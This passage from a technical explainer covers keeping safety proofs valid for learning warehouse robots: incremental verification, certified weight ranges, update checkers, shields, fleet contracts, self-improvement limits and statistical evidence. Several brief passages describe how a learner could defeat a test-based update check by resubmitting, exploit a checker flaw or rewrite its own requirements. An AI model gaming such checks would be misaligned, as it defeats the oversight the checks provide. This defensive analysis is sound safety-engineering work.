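Once a monitor has found a change, the robot may have to adjust its own settings, and the new settings could be unsafe too. To check them, Cláudio Gomes and colleagues, whose work also appears in the report by Abraham and colleagues, calculate reachable sets (the states the system could get into) during operation. Their model includes the uncertainty about how the system will behave after the adjustment, and a verified monitor checks whether any predicted behaviour would violate a safety requirement. The calculation has to finish before the robot reaches the situation it is meant to avoid, so a robot that needs ten seconds to check new settings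 should stand still, or keep to a speed already proved safe, until the check finishes.

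## Keeping a proof valid while the system learns

Retraining can change every weight in a robot's neural network, but the proofs about trained networks described so far each apply to one fixed set of weights. A company that updates its networks therefore has to find out which parts of its proof still hold.

### What an update breaks

The robot brakes at the first camera report of 2.9 metres or less, a threshold that allows for a camera error of up to 0.3 metres. Suppose the company retrains the camera's network on images from a new hall, which makes it more accurate on average but raises its largest error from 0.3 to 0.5 metres. The camera may now report slightly more than 2.9 metres when the obstacle is only 2.4 metres away. If it does, the robot drives another 0.2 metres before the next report. It then has 2.2 metres left but needs 2.4 to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 0.6 m/s.

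The camera's contract is the only premise of the proof that has become false. The brakes and the control program still meet their contracts, and the proof about the gate does not involve the camera, so the repair is small. The company can raise the threshold to 3.1 metres, or keep it at 2.9 metres and lower the top speed to 1.9 m/s. Either repair requires knowing that the error is now 0.5 metres. If a single network turned images directly into speeds, there would be no contract between camera and controller to adjust, and retraining would invalidate the whole proof.

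### Reusing the old proof

The most cautious strategy is to freeze each new version, verify it, and keep the old version running until the proof is finished. This fails if updates arrive faster than they can be verified, for example if a company retrains every hour but verification takes two hours.

Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, reuse the old proof to verify an updated network faster. Their branch-and-bound tool, IVAN, starts with the cases into which the old proof split the problem, after removing splits that had helped little. In a small example, starting afresh takes nine bound calculations, reusing the old cases takes five, and removing a useless split as well takes three. The method is sound because the cases still cover every input and IVAN checks each of them on the new weights.

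Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on networks whose weights they had rounded to 16 or 8 bits, as engineers do to make networks run faster. On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as verifying from scratch for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for the aircraft collision-avoidance networks. At 2.4 times the speed, the two-hour proof would take 50 minutes. In the best case, verification time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7 seconds.

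The advantage shrinks as the weights change more. These are the results for random changes to every weight in five image networks:

| Size of the change | Speed compared with starting afresh |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.29 to 1.97 times |
| 5% | 0.57 to 1.57 times |
| 10% | 0.57 to 1.05 times |

At 10%, reuse was slower for four of the five networks, because the old cases no longer suited the new weights.

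For updates that change only the last layer, Ugare and colleagues prove how large the change can be before the old cases may no longer be sufficient. Suppose the proof shows that the commanded speed is always at least 0.3 m/s below the limit, and that the list of numbers entering the last layer always has a length (the square root of the sum of their squares) of at most 6. If the change to the last layer's weights has a length of at most 0.05, the speed changes by at most 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 m/s, so the old cases are still sufficient.

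The old and new networks must have the same architecture, and an update can break this condition. One repair method tested in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* adds a small patch network that corrects the unsafe behaviour. The verifier did not support the patched architecture, so the paper gives no closed-loop proof for this repair.

Tools can also share work between similar questions about one network, which helps when each update raises hundreds of them. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reports speedups of up to 1.9 times from recording which combinations of ReLU states are impossible. But *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) found that the benefit of a related technique varies widely, and that it can slow verification down. The technique works poorly when different questions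 leave different ReLUs undecided, because a result general enough to cover all the questions is then too imprecise to prove anything. The paper's tool predicts whether reuse will save time, and was on average 1.13 times as fast as the earlier technique.

### Proving a whole range of weights

A company can avoid a new proof for each update by proving the requirement for a range of weights in advance. Suppose a tiny network computes a robot's speed from its distance *d* to an obstacle:

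*v* = *w* × ReLU(*d* − 1) + *b*

The distance is at most 3 metres and the speed limit is 2 m/s. Currently *w* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.1. If *w* stays between 0.7 and 0.9 and *b* between 0 and 0.2, the speed is at most 0.9 × 2 + 0.2 = 2 m/s, so this one calculation verifies every network with *w* and *b* in those ranges. If training proposes *w* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.05, a program sets *w* back to 0.9 before installing the update.

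The proposed update would have been safe, since 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 = 1.95. A different box, with *w* up to 0.95 and *b* up to 0.1, would have allowed it, so the choice of box determines what the robot can still learn.

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) computes such boxes for larger networks. The method propagates intervals through the network, as other verifiers do, but varies the weights instead of the inputs. Checking a box on an example takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network on it. An optimisation program enlarges the box as far as the requirement permits, and a final check certifies the result. The guarantee then holds for any training method and any new data, as long as every update ends inside the box.

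The intervals become less precise in deeper networks. Changes in the early layers affect every later layer, so the permitted ranges there may shrink until those layers can barely change. For a network that classifies photographs, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues retrained only the last layer after the first task. If a network has to preserve several earlier abilities, its weights must stay in the overlap of several boxes, which shrinks as boxes are added. The largest box is not always the most useful. In one of their tests, the boxes that allowed the best performance on the next task appeared early in the optimisation, and later enlargements mostly affected weights that hardly mattered.

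The guarantee in their experiments is a minimum average accuracy on earlier tasks. A camera's distance estimates can be very accurate on average even if one is wrong by 0.5 metres, so such a guarantee would not restore the braking proof.

*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) obtains a guarantee about every decision by restricting the problem to finitely many states and actions. For each state in which some action is dangerous, a program lists the safe actions. The network assigns a probability to each action, and the robot takes the most probable. If at most *M* actions are safe in any state, the robot will choose a safe one whenever their combined probability is above *M*/(*M* + 1). With three safe actions, that threshold is 75%. At least one of them then has a probability above 25%, while all the unsafe actions together have less than 25%. The method finds a box of weights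 in which this condition holds for every state that has a dangerous action.

The theorem requires four conditions: there are finitely many states and actions, every dangerous state has a safe action, the original network passes the probability test, and the robot always takes the most probable action. If the robot needs time to brake, moves that make a collision unavoidable must also count as dangerous, or the second condition may fail.

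Anisimov and colleagues tested the method in *Frozen Lake*, a game in which an agent crosses a small grid without falling into holes. They trained it on one layout, retrained it on another and then tested it on the first again:

| Retraining method | Dangerous states with a safe choice | Runs without a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 88% | 10% |
| Penalty for changing important weights | 94% | 60% |
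| Weights confined to the box | 100% | 100% |

All three methods learned the new layout perfectly, but the guarantee covers only the old one. If the operator moves the shelves, the proof doesn't show that the robot avoids them in their new positions.

One can also bound how far training can move the weights. If each step changes no weight by more than 0.0001, a thousand steps change none by more than 0.1. A box that extends 0.1 in each direction from the current weights will contain the weights throughout those thousand steps, so no program has to push them back into it. Anisimov and colleagues mention related work that uses ranges of weights to prove robustness to changes in the training data.

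### Verifying the check that accepts updates

Instead of analysing the learner, an engineer can verify a program that decides which of its updates reach the robot. The proof uses the invariant "the installed network has passed the check". This is true at the start if the first network passed, and every replacement preserves it. The learner may be complicated, faulty or even malicious. The engineer has to prove four things:

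- The check accepts only networks that meet the requirement.
- The robot runs exactly the version that passed, with the same rounding.
- No other program can change the weights.
- The robot switches versions only when this is safe, for example while it is standing still.

*Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) describes one such procedure, which trains a controller, fixes its weights and tries to prove that the control loop is stable. If the proof fails, the procedure trains again with a penalty, tightens a limit on the weights, changes the architecture or starts from a simpler controller that already has a proof. Sartaj, Esterle and colleagues (2025) describe a similar step in *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics*, called "Legitimate", which checks each planned adaptation before the robot carries it out. They also want companies to install updates on a few robots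 first and to be able to reverse them, but they consider a complete process for mixed fleets an open problem.

A strict check may reject every update, so the robot never improves. Keeping the old version is safe only while the assumptions behind its proof hold. If the company retrained the camera's network because the old one works poorly under new lamps, rejecting the update leaves the robot with the old network, and it has to slow down or stop.

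Repeated attempts can defeat a check that relies on tests. If each unsafe network independently has a 1% chance of passing and the learner submits a hundred of them, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes. A sound proof check doesn't have this weakness, because it never accepts an unsafe network, however many the learner submits.

### Learning only among proved actions

The fourth strategy, which Nathan Fulton and André Platzer developed in 2018, lets the network change freely but restricts what the robot may do. As Fulton and colleagues describe it, a learning car or robot may always brake, but may accelerate only where a proved rule, such as the one for the stop sign, allows it. The restriction works like a shield that is already active during training. The proof covers every possible sequence of permitted actions, so it applies to the network at every stage of training.

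The network may never learn to stay safe without the restriction. When Fulton and colleagues penalised the network for each forbidden action it attempted, its performance fell and it did not learn to avoid unsafe states. An operator should therefore not remove the restriction after training.

The rule is wrong if the model behind it is wrong. On the wet floor, for example, a robot at 2 m/s needs about 4.6 metres instead of 2.41. Fulton and Platzer first responded by letting the robot choose actions that reduce the difference between the model's predictions and what happens. Fulton and colleagues say this seems to work when errors are small and intermittent, but they do not consider it very principled.

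*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) instead changes the model and its proof together, using a library of five kinds of update. One kind inserts measured values. The stop-sign theorem holds for every positive braking rate, so a robot that measures 0.5 m/s² can insert this number into the rule and get the correct distance, 4.6 metres, without a new proof. Another kind adds a disturbance to the equations of motion. If acceleration and braking may each differ from 1 m/s² by up to 0.1 m/s², the required distance at 2 m/s rises from 2.41 to 2.68 metres.

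A robot can also learn the model itself. In exploratory experiments by Fulton and colleagues, a program that knew only which actions were available learned their effects and derived far better restrictions than those based on the original assumptions. Sartaj and colleagues point out that a robot that never changes speed learns nothing about its own inertia, so it may have to carry out experiments to get suitable data. These experiments must also be safe, for example a brake test on an empty stretch of floor.

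### The limit on checking arbitrary updates

If an update may replace the controller with any program, then by Rice's theorem no algorithm can accept every safe program and reject every unsafe one. An update check can still accept only programs that come with a proof of safety, but it will then reject some safe programs too.

Predicting what a learner will propose is also impossible in general, even if each proposal is easy to judge. Suppose a learner simulates one step of a two-counter machine before each update. While the machine is running, the learner proposes the current network again. If the machine halts, the learner proposes a network that commands 3 m/s, which is unsafe. Predicting whether this learner will ever propose an unsafe update therefore requires solving the halting problem. An update check avoids this problem because it judges only the current proposal.

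If the architecture and the precision of the weights are fixed, the number of possible networks is finite. A network with a million 16-bit weights has 2¹⁶'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, a number with about 4.8 million digits. An algorithm could in principle check them all, but there are too many for any computer to check in practice. A single proof can cover a range of weights, and if the range leaves each weight 16 possible values, the proof covers 2⁴'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ networks. That is still only one in 2¹²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ of all settings, so the method is useful only if training finds good networks near the current one.

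### Several robots that learn at once

Suppose robot A follows robot B at 2 m/s with a gap of 3.5 metres, and B never brakes harder than 1 m/s². Under the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety formula, A needs only 2.25 metres, so its company retrains it to keep a gap of 2.5 metres. On the same day, B's company retrains B to brake at up to 2 m/s². This raises the gap A needs to 3.25 metres, which is still less than its old gap of 3.5. Each company has verified that its update is safe with the other robot's old version, but with both updates in use, A keeps a gap of 2.5 metres when it needs 3.25.

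One solution is to install updates one at a time and verify each against the current fleet. If 20 robots each update once an hour and every check takes ten minutes, this requires 200 minutes of checking per hour. Installing updates in parallel is worse because each of the 20 robots may have either its old or its new version, which gives 2²⁰, or about a million, possible combinations of versions.

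Contracts avoid this problem if each company verifies its robots against the contract instead of the other robots' current behaviour. Robot A may rely on robot B braking at no more than 1 m/s² only if B's contract requires it, and B's company may not install an update that violates the contract. Changes to the contract must be made in the right order. For example, every robot must switch to the longer gap before any robot may brake harder.

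Adding robots can also leave most of a proof valid. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) adds vehicles to a group whose controllers already have proofs. Reusing those controllers and some of their local proofs cut verification time from 236 to 61 seconds for a line of human-driven and automated vehicles.

If no contract is available, one robot's proof can allow for a range of behaviour by the other. In *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022) describe a drone that has to land wherever it loses its radio connection, and a delivery robot that might be underneath. They suggest making the drone's plan robust against random movements by the robot, because the drone's designer doesn't control it. But a robot that learns does not move randomly. If it finds that the quickest way to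 its customers is along the drone's usual route, it will be underneath the drone more often than the calculation assumed. A proof that allows any movement up to a top speed would still hold, but would leave the drone with fewer permitted routes.

Even if every update is safe, robots can get stuck. Two robots that meet in an aisle may each learn that the other gives way, and then both wait for the other to do so. Preventing this requires a rule about who moves first that learning cannot change.

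### Robots that verify themselves again

Leahy and colleagues want a learning robot to assess how far its changes have weakened its original verification, and to warn its users. More ambitiously, the robot might verify itself again by running new simulations or tests, though they note that the system doing this would be a challenge to verify.

Formal proofs avoid much of this challenge because a small, fixed checker can test any proof that the learning part of the robot finds. Engineers need to verify this checker only once, but they still have to make sure that the robot cannot rewrite its own requirements. Simulations and tests have no equivalent checker, because a robot that chooses its own tests may miss the situations in which it has become worse.

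The checker could in principle be updated too, but Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits this. A consistent proof system that includes ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so the old checker can't approve a new one by proving that their shared logic is free of contradictions. It can approve a faster checker if there is a proof that the new one accepts exactly the same proofs as the old one.

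Robots also need a record of what each proof depends on. An *assurance case* is a structured argument that links a safety claim to its evidence. In a *dynamic assurance case*, the system keeps these links up to date while it runs. The claim "the robot stops in time" might rest on this evidence:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | After the camera update |
|---|---|---|
| The robot stops within 2.4 m | Today's brake test | Still valid |
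| The camera's error is at most 0.3 m | Tests of version 7 | No evidence for version 8 |
| A threshold of 2.9 m is enough | Calculation from the two claims above | Calculation correct, but one premise unsupported |

The robot can then identify the missing evidence and return to version 7 until someone tests version 8. Sartaj and colleagues describe AC-ROS, a system that already uses assurance cases to guide a robot's adaptations. The table works only if someone has recorded every dependency. If the brake controller also uses the camera and nobody has recorded this, the first row will wrongly remain "still valid".

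Bakirtzis and colleagues propose to change a system's permissions as well as its evidence. In their "dynamic certification", each approval covers a particular use in a particular context and is revised as developers learn more, much as regulators first approve a drug for limited uses. A new camera network might begin in a laboratory, then work in the hall at night under supervision, and later work there in the daytime. An update that changes its behaviour could send it back a stage.

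### What a better learner can get accepted

Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, asks what a self-improving system can achieve if its checker stays the same. Suppose a program adapts robots to new halls. Each task is to adapt a network to one hall, and a checker examines a record of the changes. The program may normally change only the network's last layer, but with an engineer's permission it may also change the second-last. Lu distinguishes the tasks that have an acceptable solution under the normal rules from the larger set of tasks that have one with any support the system allows. He calls the larger set the "closure frontier".

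His theorem compares an old and a new version of such a system. It has two main conditions:

- If the new checker accepts a task with a given record, the old checker would accept that task with the same record.
- Every record that the new version permits under its normal rules is one that the old version permitted with some form of support.

Every task that the new version can get accepted under its normal rules then lies within the old version's frontier, because the old version permitted the task's record and the old checker would have accepted the task with it. Lu calls the criterion elementary. Both versions must use the same definition of a correct solution and the same record format, and their checkers must accept only correct solutions. A checker may use randomness if it accepts each complete submission with a probability of either at most one third or at least two thirds.

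In the warehouse, a better learner may therefore find acceptable updates sooner, but it cannot get a task accepted that requires changes to the first layer unless the permissions or the checker has changed. The theorem assumes a sound checker, so it does not show that the accepted updates are safe. If the checker has a flaw, a better learner may find that flaw sooner.

Lu illustrates the difference with small programs that combine eight yes-or-no inputs. With full editing permissions, an acceptable program existed for 2,187 tasks. Two search methods could solve the same tasks, but trying programs blindly took 1,094 calls to the checker on average, while a search that remembered earlier counterexamples took about 10. Under narrower permissions, only 81 tasks had a solution, however good the search. These experiments involved no neural network.

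Choosing the best of several acceptable updates is a separate problem. Lu stresses that a higher test score alone does not show that a new version will work better in use. He calls for fresh tests for each comparison, an allowance for differences between the tests and real use, and a limit on the total risk of a wrong choice across all updates. For example, a company could keep that total within 5% over a hundred updates by limiting the risk for each one to 0.05%.

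## Using statistical evidence where proof stops

The braking proof assumes that the camera is never wrong by more than 0.3 metres, and nobody can prove that assumption. The company can only compare the camera's reports with measured distances on many runs and estimate the probability that the error exceeds 0.3 metres. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how well the test runs represent future ones.

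### How long to test

The simplest statistical evidence is operation without a failure. Suppose accidents happen independently at a constant rate of *r* per hour. The probability of having none in *T* hours is then *e*⁻ʳᵀ. To rule out a rate of *r* or more, the operator tests for long enough that a fleet with this rate would have at most a small chance *a* of getting through without an accident:

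*e*⁻ʳᵀ ≤ *a*, which means *T* ≥ ln(1/*a*)/*r*

Leahy and colleagues gave the example of less than one accident per million hours. For *a* = 5%, ln(20) is about 3.0, so the test takes 3.0 million hours. A fleet of 1,000 robots working 20 hours a day would finish in 150 days. Cars need far more testing because fatal accidents are so rare. According to the research organisation RAND, Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do better would take about 275 million miles without a death.

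*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that "95% confidence" here means an unacceptable system would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. It does not mean that a system that passed has a 95% chance of being acceptable. Suppose 900 of 1,000 fleets have one accident per million hours and the other 100 never have any. About 45 of the bad fleets pass the test, along with all 100 good ones, so about 31% of the fleets that pass are bad.

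### After an accident or an update

If an accident happens during the 150 days, the fleet fails the test. Even a fleet ten times safer than required has a 26% chance of at least one accident in 3.0 million hours. A test that allows one accident takes 4.74 million hours, or 237 days, to give the same confidence. The operator has to choose this test in advance. If the operator plans for 150 days and extends the test only after an accident, a fleet with an accident rate of exactly one per million hours has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

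Software updates are a problem because the formula assumes a constant accident rate. If the company updates its network every 30 days, each version runs for only 600,000 hours. If no accident occurs in that time, the company can show that the rate is below five per million hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make the system. Hours from earlier versions still count if the company can show by other means, such as re-verification, that the update has not made the robots less safe.

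### Rates too low to test

Butler and Finelli applied this kind of calculation to aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. For software to have at most a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour flight, its mean time to failure must be about 10¹⁰ hours. One failure would take 1.14 million years on average to appear with one copy of the system running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. The warehouse's 1,000 robots would need about 4,100 years without a failure to demonstrate this failure rate with 95% confidence.

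Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with a different argument. In their analysis, an observer who knows only that a program has run for *t* hours without failing should give it only a 50% chance of running for another *t* hours without failing. Finding and fixing faults does not help enough, because testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures first, and the rest take longer and longer to find. In one system they studied, the estimated mean time to the next failure grew 3.6-fold while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold.

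Engineers cannot rely on redundancy to get around this, because Butler and Finelli showed that testing cannot establish that separate versions of a program fail independently. Suppose three teams each write a version and the system follows the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, the majority fails on only about three inputs in a trillion. Testing cannot confirm such a low rate of joint failure. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, independence implies that they fail together about once in ten billion hours. The true figure might be once in ten million hours, and a hundred years of testing would probably not reveal the difference.

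Evidence also contradicts the assumption that failures are independent. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together much more often than independent versions would have. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are difficult for everyone. A pallet wrapped in reflective film, for example, could be difficult for several companies' neural networks.

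In a later review, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini stressed that they had never set a fixed numerical limit. Faster computers can simulate far more operation than in 1993. The main doubt is then whether the simulator is realistic and evaluates the results correctly.

A proof can supply some of the missing confidence. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021) consider a system simple enough that verification justifies, say, 90% confidence that it has no dangerous design fault. A robot's safety monitor might be that simple, though its neural network would not be. If the system operates for some period without a mishap, the probability that it will then operate safely for five times as long is at least 94%, however the remaining 10% is distributed over possible failure rates. A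 year without a mishap therefore supports a prediction for the next five years if the fleet stays the same size, but for only about 1.45 years if the fleet grows steadily from the start, because a larger fleet accumulates the same operating hours sooner. The calculation assumes that the robots and their use stay the same, and a single mishap caused by a design fault would invalidate it.

### Probabilistic model checking

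A *probabilistic model checker* calculates the probability that a model meets a requirement. In the simplest kind of model, a *Markov chain*, the probabilities of the next step depend only on the current state. Suppose a camera has five chances to report a pallet before it is too late to brake. It misses the pallet the first time with a probability of 1%, but after one miss it misses again with a probability of 60%, because the next image is nearly the same. The probability of five misses in a row is:

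0.01 × 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.0013

That is about one approach in 770. If the misses were independent, it would be one in ten billion.

The theorem proves that the probability of a collision in the model is at most 0.13%. This applies to the real robot only if the model's probabilities are right. If the 60% should have been 70%, the result would be 0.24%. The company can instead enter a range, such as 50% to 70%, and the checker then calculates the worst case within it. A model can also leave another company's decisions open, and the checker then calculates the highest probability of a collision that any sequence of those decisions could produce.

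*Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) reviews applications of the method, from airbags to mobile robots in offices and care homes. The robots used it repeatedly to plan their tasks as their maps changed. One analysis of the Bluetooth protocol used models with more than ten billion states. Engineers have also included a learned perception component in a model by representing how often it is wrong, which again requires data.

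### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* uses measured errors to set a limit on the next error without assuming a shape for their distribution. It requires only that the old and new measurements are *exchangeable*, meaning that they were equally likely to occur in any order. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) state the exact guarantee in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*: if we sort *N* measured errors from smallest to largest, the next error will be no larger than the one at position (*N* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, with a probability of at least 1 − α.

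For example, suppose a company records the camera's largest error on each of nine runs, in metres:

0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.21, 0.26, 0.34

For 80%, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the limit is 0.26 metres. The tenth run's error is equally likely to be the smallest of the ten, the second smallest and so on, so it has at least an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest. In that case, it is at most 0.26 metres. For 95%, the position would be 10, but there are only nine measurements, so the method gives no limit. The company needs at least 19 runs for 95% and 999 for 99.9%.

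The 80% is an average over all the sets of nine runs that the company might have recorded. With an unlucky set, the limit is too low. If errors vary continuously, a limit calculated this way has a 7% chance of covering fewer than 60% of future runs. Recording more runs reduces this risk.

Successive images within a run are similar, so their errors are not exchangeable. Using the largest error of each run as one measurement also avoids this problem. One could instead calculate a separate limit for each moment of the run, but the permitted failure probabilities would then have to add up to 5%. For a 40-second crossing with a report every 0.1 seconds, each report would be allowed a 0.0125% chance of failure, which would require 7,999 runs instead of 19.

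### New members and shared networks

The old measurements may not represent a robot that joins the fleet later. If its camera sits half a metre higher, its errors are not exchangeable with those of the other robots, so the 0.26 metres and the 60% in the Markov chain may not apply to it. The data can also change for robots whose own software stays the same. If the robot ahead learns to drive closer to the one in front of it, or a larger fleet blocks the view more often, a camera records scenes that were rare during the tests.

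Robots that share one network do not fail independently either. Suppose 1,000 robots use the same network, and low sun makes it fail on one day in a hundred, on average. A month's test provides 30,000 robot-days of data but only 30 different days, so there is a 74% chance that none of them has low sun. To show with 95% confidence that such days are rarer than one in a hundred, the test would need 299 days without one, however many robots take part. On a day with low sun, all the robots fail together, so none can serve as a backup for another.

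### Allowing for a limited shift

If the operator can limit how much conditions will change, elementary probability is enough to calculate how far a statistical guarantee could weaken. If the change alters the probability of any event by at most 3 percentage points, a 95% guarantee falls to 92% at worst. To keep 95%, the company has to calibrate for 98%, which takes at least 49 runs instead of 19 and usually gives a larger error limit, so the robot has to brake earlier. If instead no kind of situation becomes more than twice as common, the failure probability at most doubles, and the accident test has to last 6.0 million hours instead of 3.0 million to support the same claim.

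Other methods use more information about the change:

- **Weighting:** If evening runs made up 10% of the data but will make up half of future runs, each evening measurement counts five times as much as before. This assumes that the camera's errors in the evening stay the same, and it makes the limit depend on fewer measurements.
- **Continual adjustment:** A method by Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès raises the limit after each run that exceeds it and lowers it slightly after each run that does not. In the long run, the share of runs that exceed the limit approaches the target, even if conditions change arbitrarily. But someone has to measure the true error after every run, and the guarantee covers the average, so many bad runs can still occur in a row.
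- **Prior knowledge about the change:** Zhao and colleagues calculate the most pessimistic conclusion that is compatible with limited beliefs about the failure rates before and after an update or a move, for example to a less demanding environment.

No method can determine from the old data how large a future change will be, so the operator has to assume a limit on the change or enforce one, for example by admitting a new type of camera only after its owner supplies measurements from this warehouse.

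### Networks with a memory

A robot whose network has a memory (a recurrent network) may act differently in the same place depending on what happened before. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, May 2026) presents a method that estimates what share of the possible memory contents leads to a bad action in a given situation. Marzari and Marchesini show that calculating this share exactly is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a yes-or-no puzzle like the dispatcher's.

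Their tool, RNN-ProVe, works in three steps:

1. It records which memory contents occur in which situations during training, and trains a classifier to recognise the ones that can really occur.
2. It generates random memory contents and keeps those that the classifier accepts.
3. It runs the network on each of these and counts the bad actions.

The stated guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − δ, the estimate is within a margin ε of the true share. The margin is the sum of the classifier's measured error rate and two allowances for chance, one for the test of the classifier and one for the final count. If the error rate is 1% and the allowances are 2 percentage points each, the margin is 5 percentage points. Reaching 99.9% confidence then takes about 10,400 samples for the test and another 10,400 for the count.

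Marzari and Marchesini tested a single agent that has to avoid obstacles on a grid, and two agents that have to push a box together. These are the average results for ten networks per task, at a stated confidence of 99%:

| Task | Memory units | Share of bad actions | Margin (percentage points) | Slower, exact count with the same classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4 × 4 grid | 4 | 1.42% | 1.00 | 1.43% after 216 s |
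| Navigation, 8 × 8 grid | 8 | 13.37% | 1.05 | 13.01% after 1,051 s |
| Navigation, 16 × 16 grid | 12 | 0.79% | 2.61 | No result in 45 minutes |
| Box, 10 × 10 grid | 16 | 1.18% | 1.76 | Not applicable |
| Box, 20 × 20 grid | 32 | 1.73% | 2.12 | Not applicable |

RNN-ProVe took less than 0.05 seconds in each case. The classifier is essential because most random memory contents never occur in practice. Without it, the estimate for the smallest grid was 23.87%.

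However, the proof of the guarantee has a gap, because it assumes that a classifier can distort the result by no more than its error rate. On the largest navigation grid, the classifier was wrong in 1.64% of its test cases and accepted only 12.7% of the random samples. If 1.64% of all samples were wrongly accepted, they would make up about 13% of the accepted ones, which could distort the result by far more than the stated 2.61 points. The result's agreement with the exact count does not rule this out, because both used the same classifier.

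The percentages also differ from accident rates because they count every accepted memory content equally, although some may occur in nearly every run and others almost never. For two agents, the tool reports the share for the worse agent, but the chance that at least one of them acts badly can be higher. Measuring rare failures this way also takes many samples, because halving an allowance requires four times as many.

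### Putting a statistical bound into a proof

A proof that assumes a camera error of at most 0.3 metres can use a statistical bound on that error as its premise. Geng and colleagues prove that if the error stays within its limit throughout a run with probability at least 1 − α, and a worst-case proof shows that every run within the limit is safe, then a run is safe with probability at least 1 − α. This holds because a run can become unsafe only after the error has exceeded its limit.

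Suppose the company records the largest camera error on each of 199 runs, and the 198th smallest is 0.3 metres. The camera error on the next run then has at least a 99% probability of staying within 0.3 metres, and the company can use the braking proof to derive a probability of stopping in time. The measurements must come from robots that use the same control program as the next run. If the company changes the braking threshold from 2.9 to 3.1 metres, the robots stop in different places and their cameras record different images, so the company needs new measurements.

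A single error limit can make the robot too cautious if the camera is much less accurate at a distance. Geng and colleagues therefore divide the possible states into regions and calculate a separate limit for each, with failure probabilities that add up to α. In tests on a simulated car that has to climb a hill and on a small racing car, these regional limits gave tighter predictions of where the car could go than limits that depended only on time.

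The proof does not make rare errors easier to measure. If a robot brakes for an obstacle ten times an hour, one accident per million hours corresponds to one accident in ten million runs. Conformal prediction would need almost ten million calibration runs to support that figure. The 99% in the example would permit one failure every ten hours, although the actual collision rate may be much lower because not every excessive error causes a collision.

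An accurate summary would therefore include the conditions and assumptions: "On the next run under the same conditions as our 199 test runs, with version 7 of the camera network and the same control program, there is at least a 99% probability that the robot will stop before a stationary obstacle at least 20 cm high. This assumes that the camera reports every 0.1 seconds and first reports while the obstacle is more than 2.4 metres away, and that the robot never exceeds 2 m/s and stops within 2.4 metres of the braking command." Shortening this to "The robot has been proved 99% safe" would be misleading.
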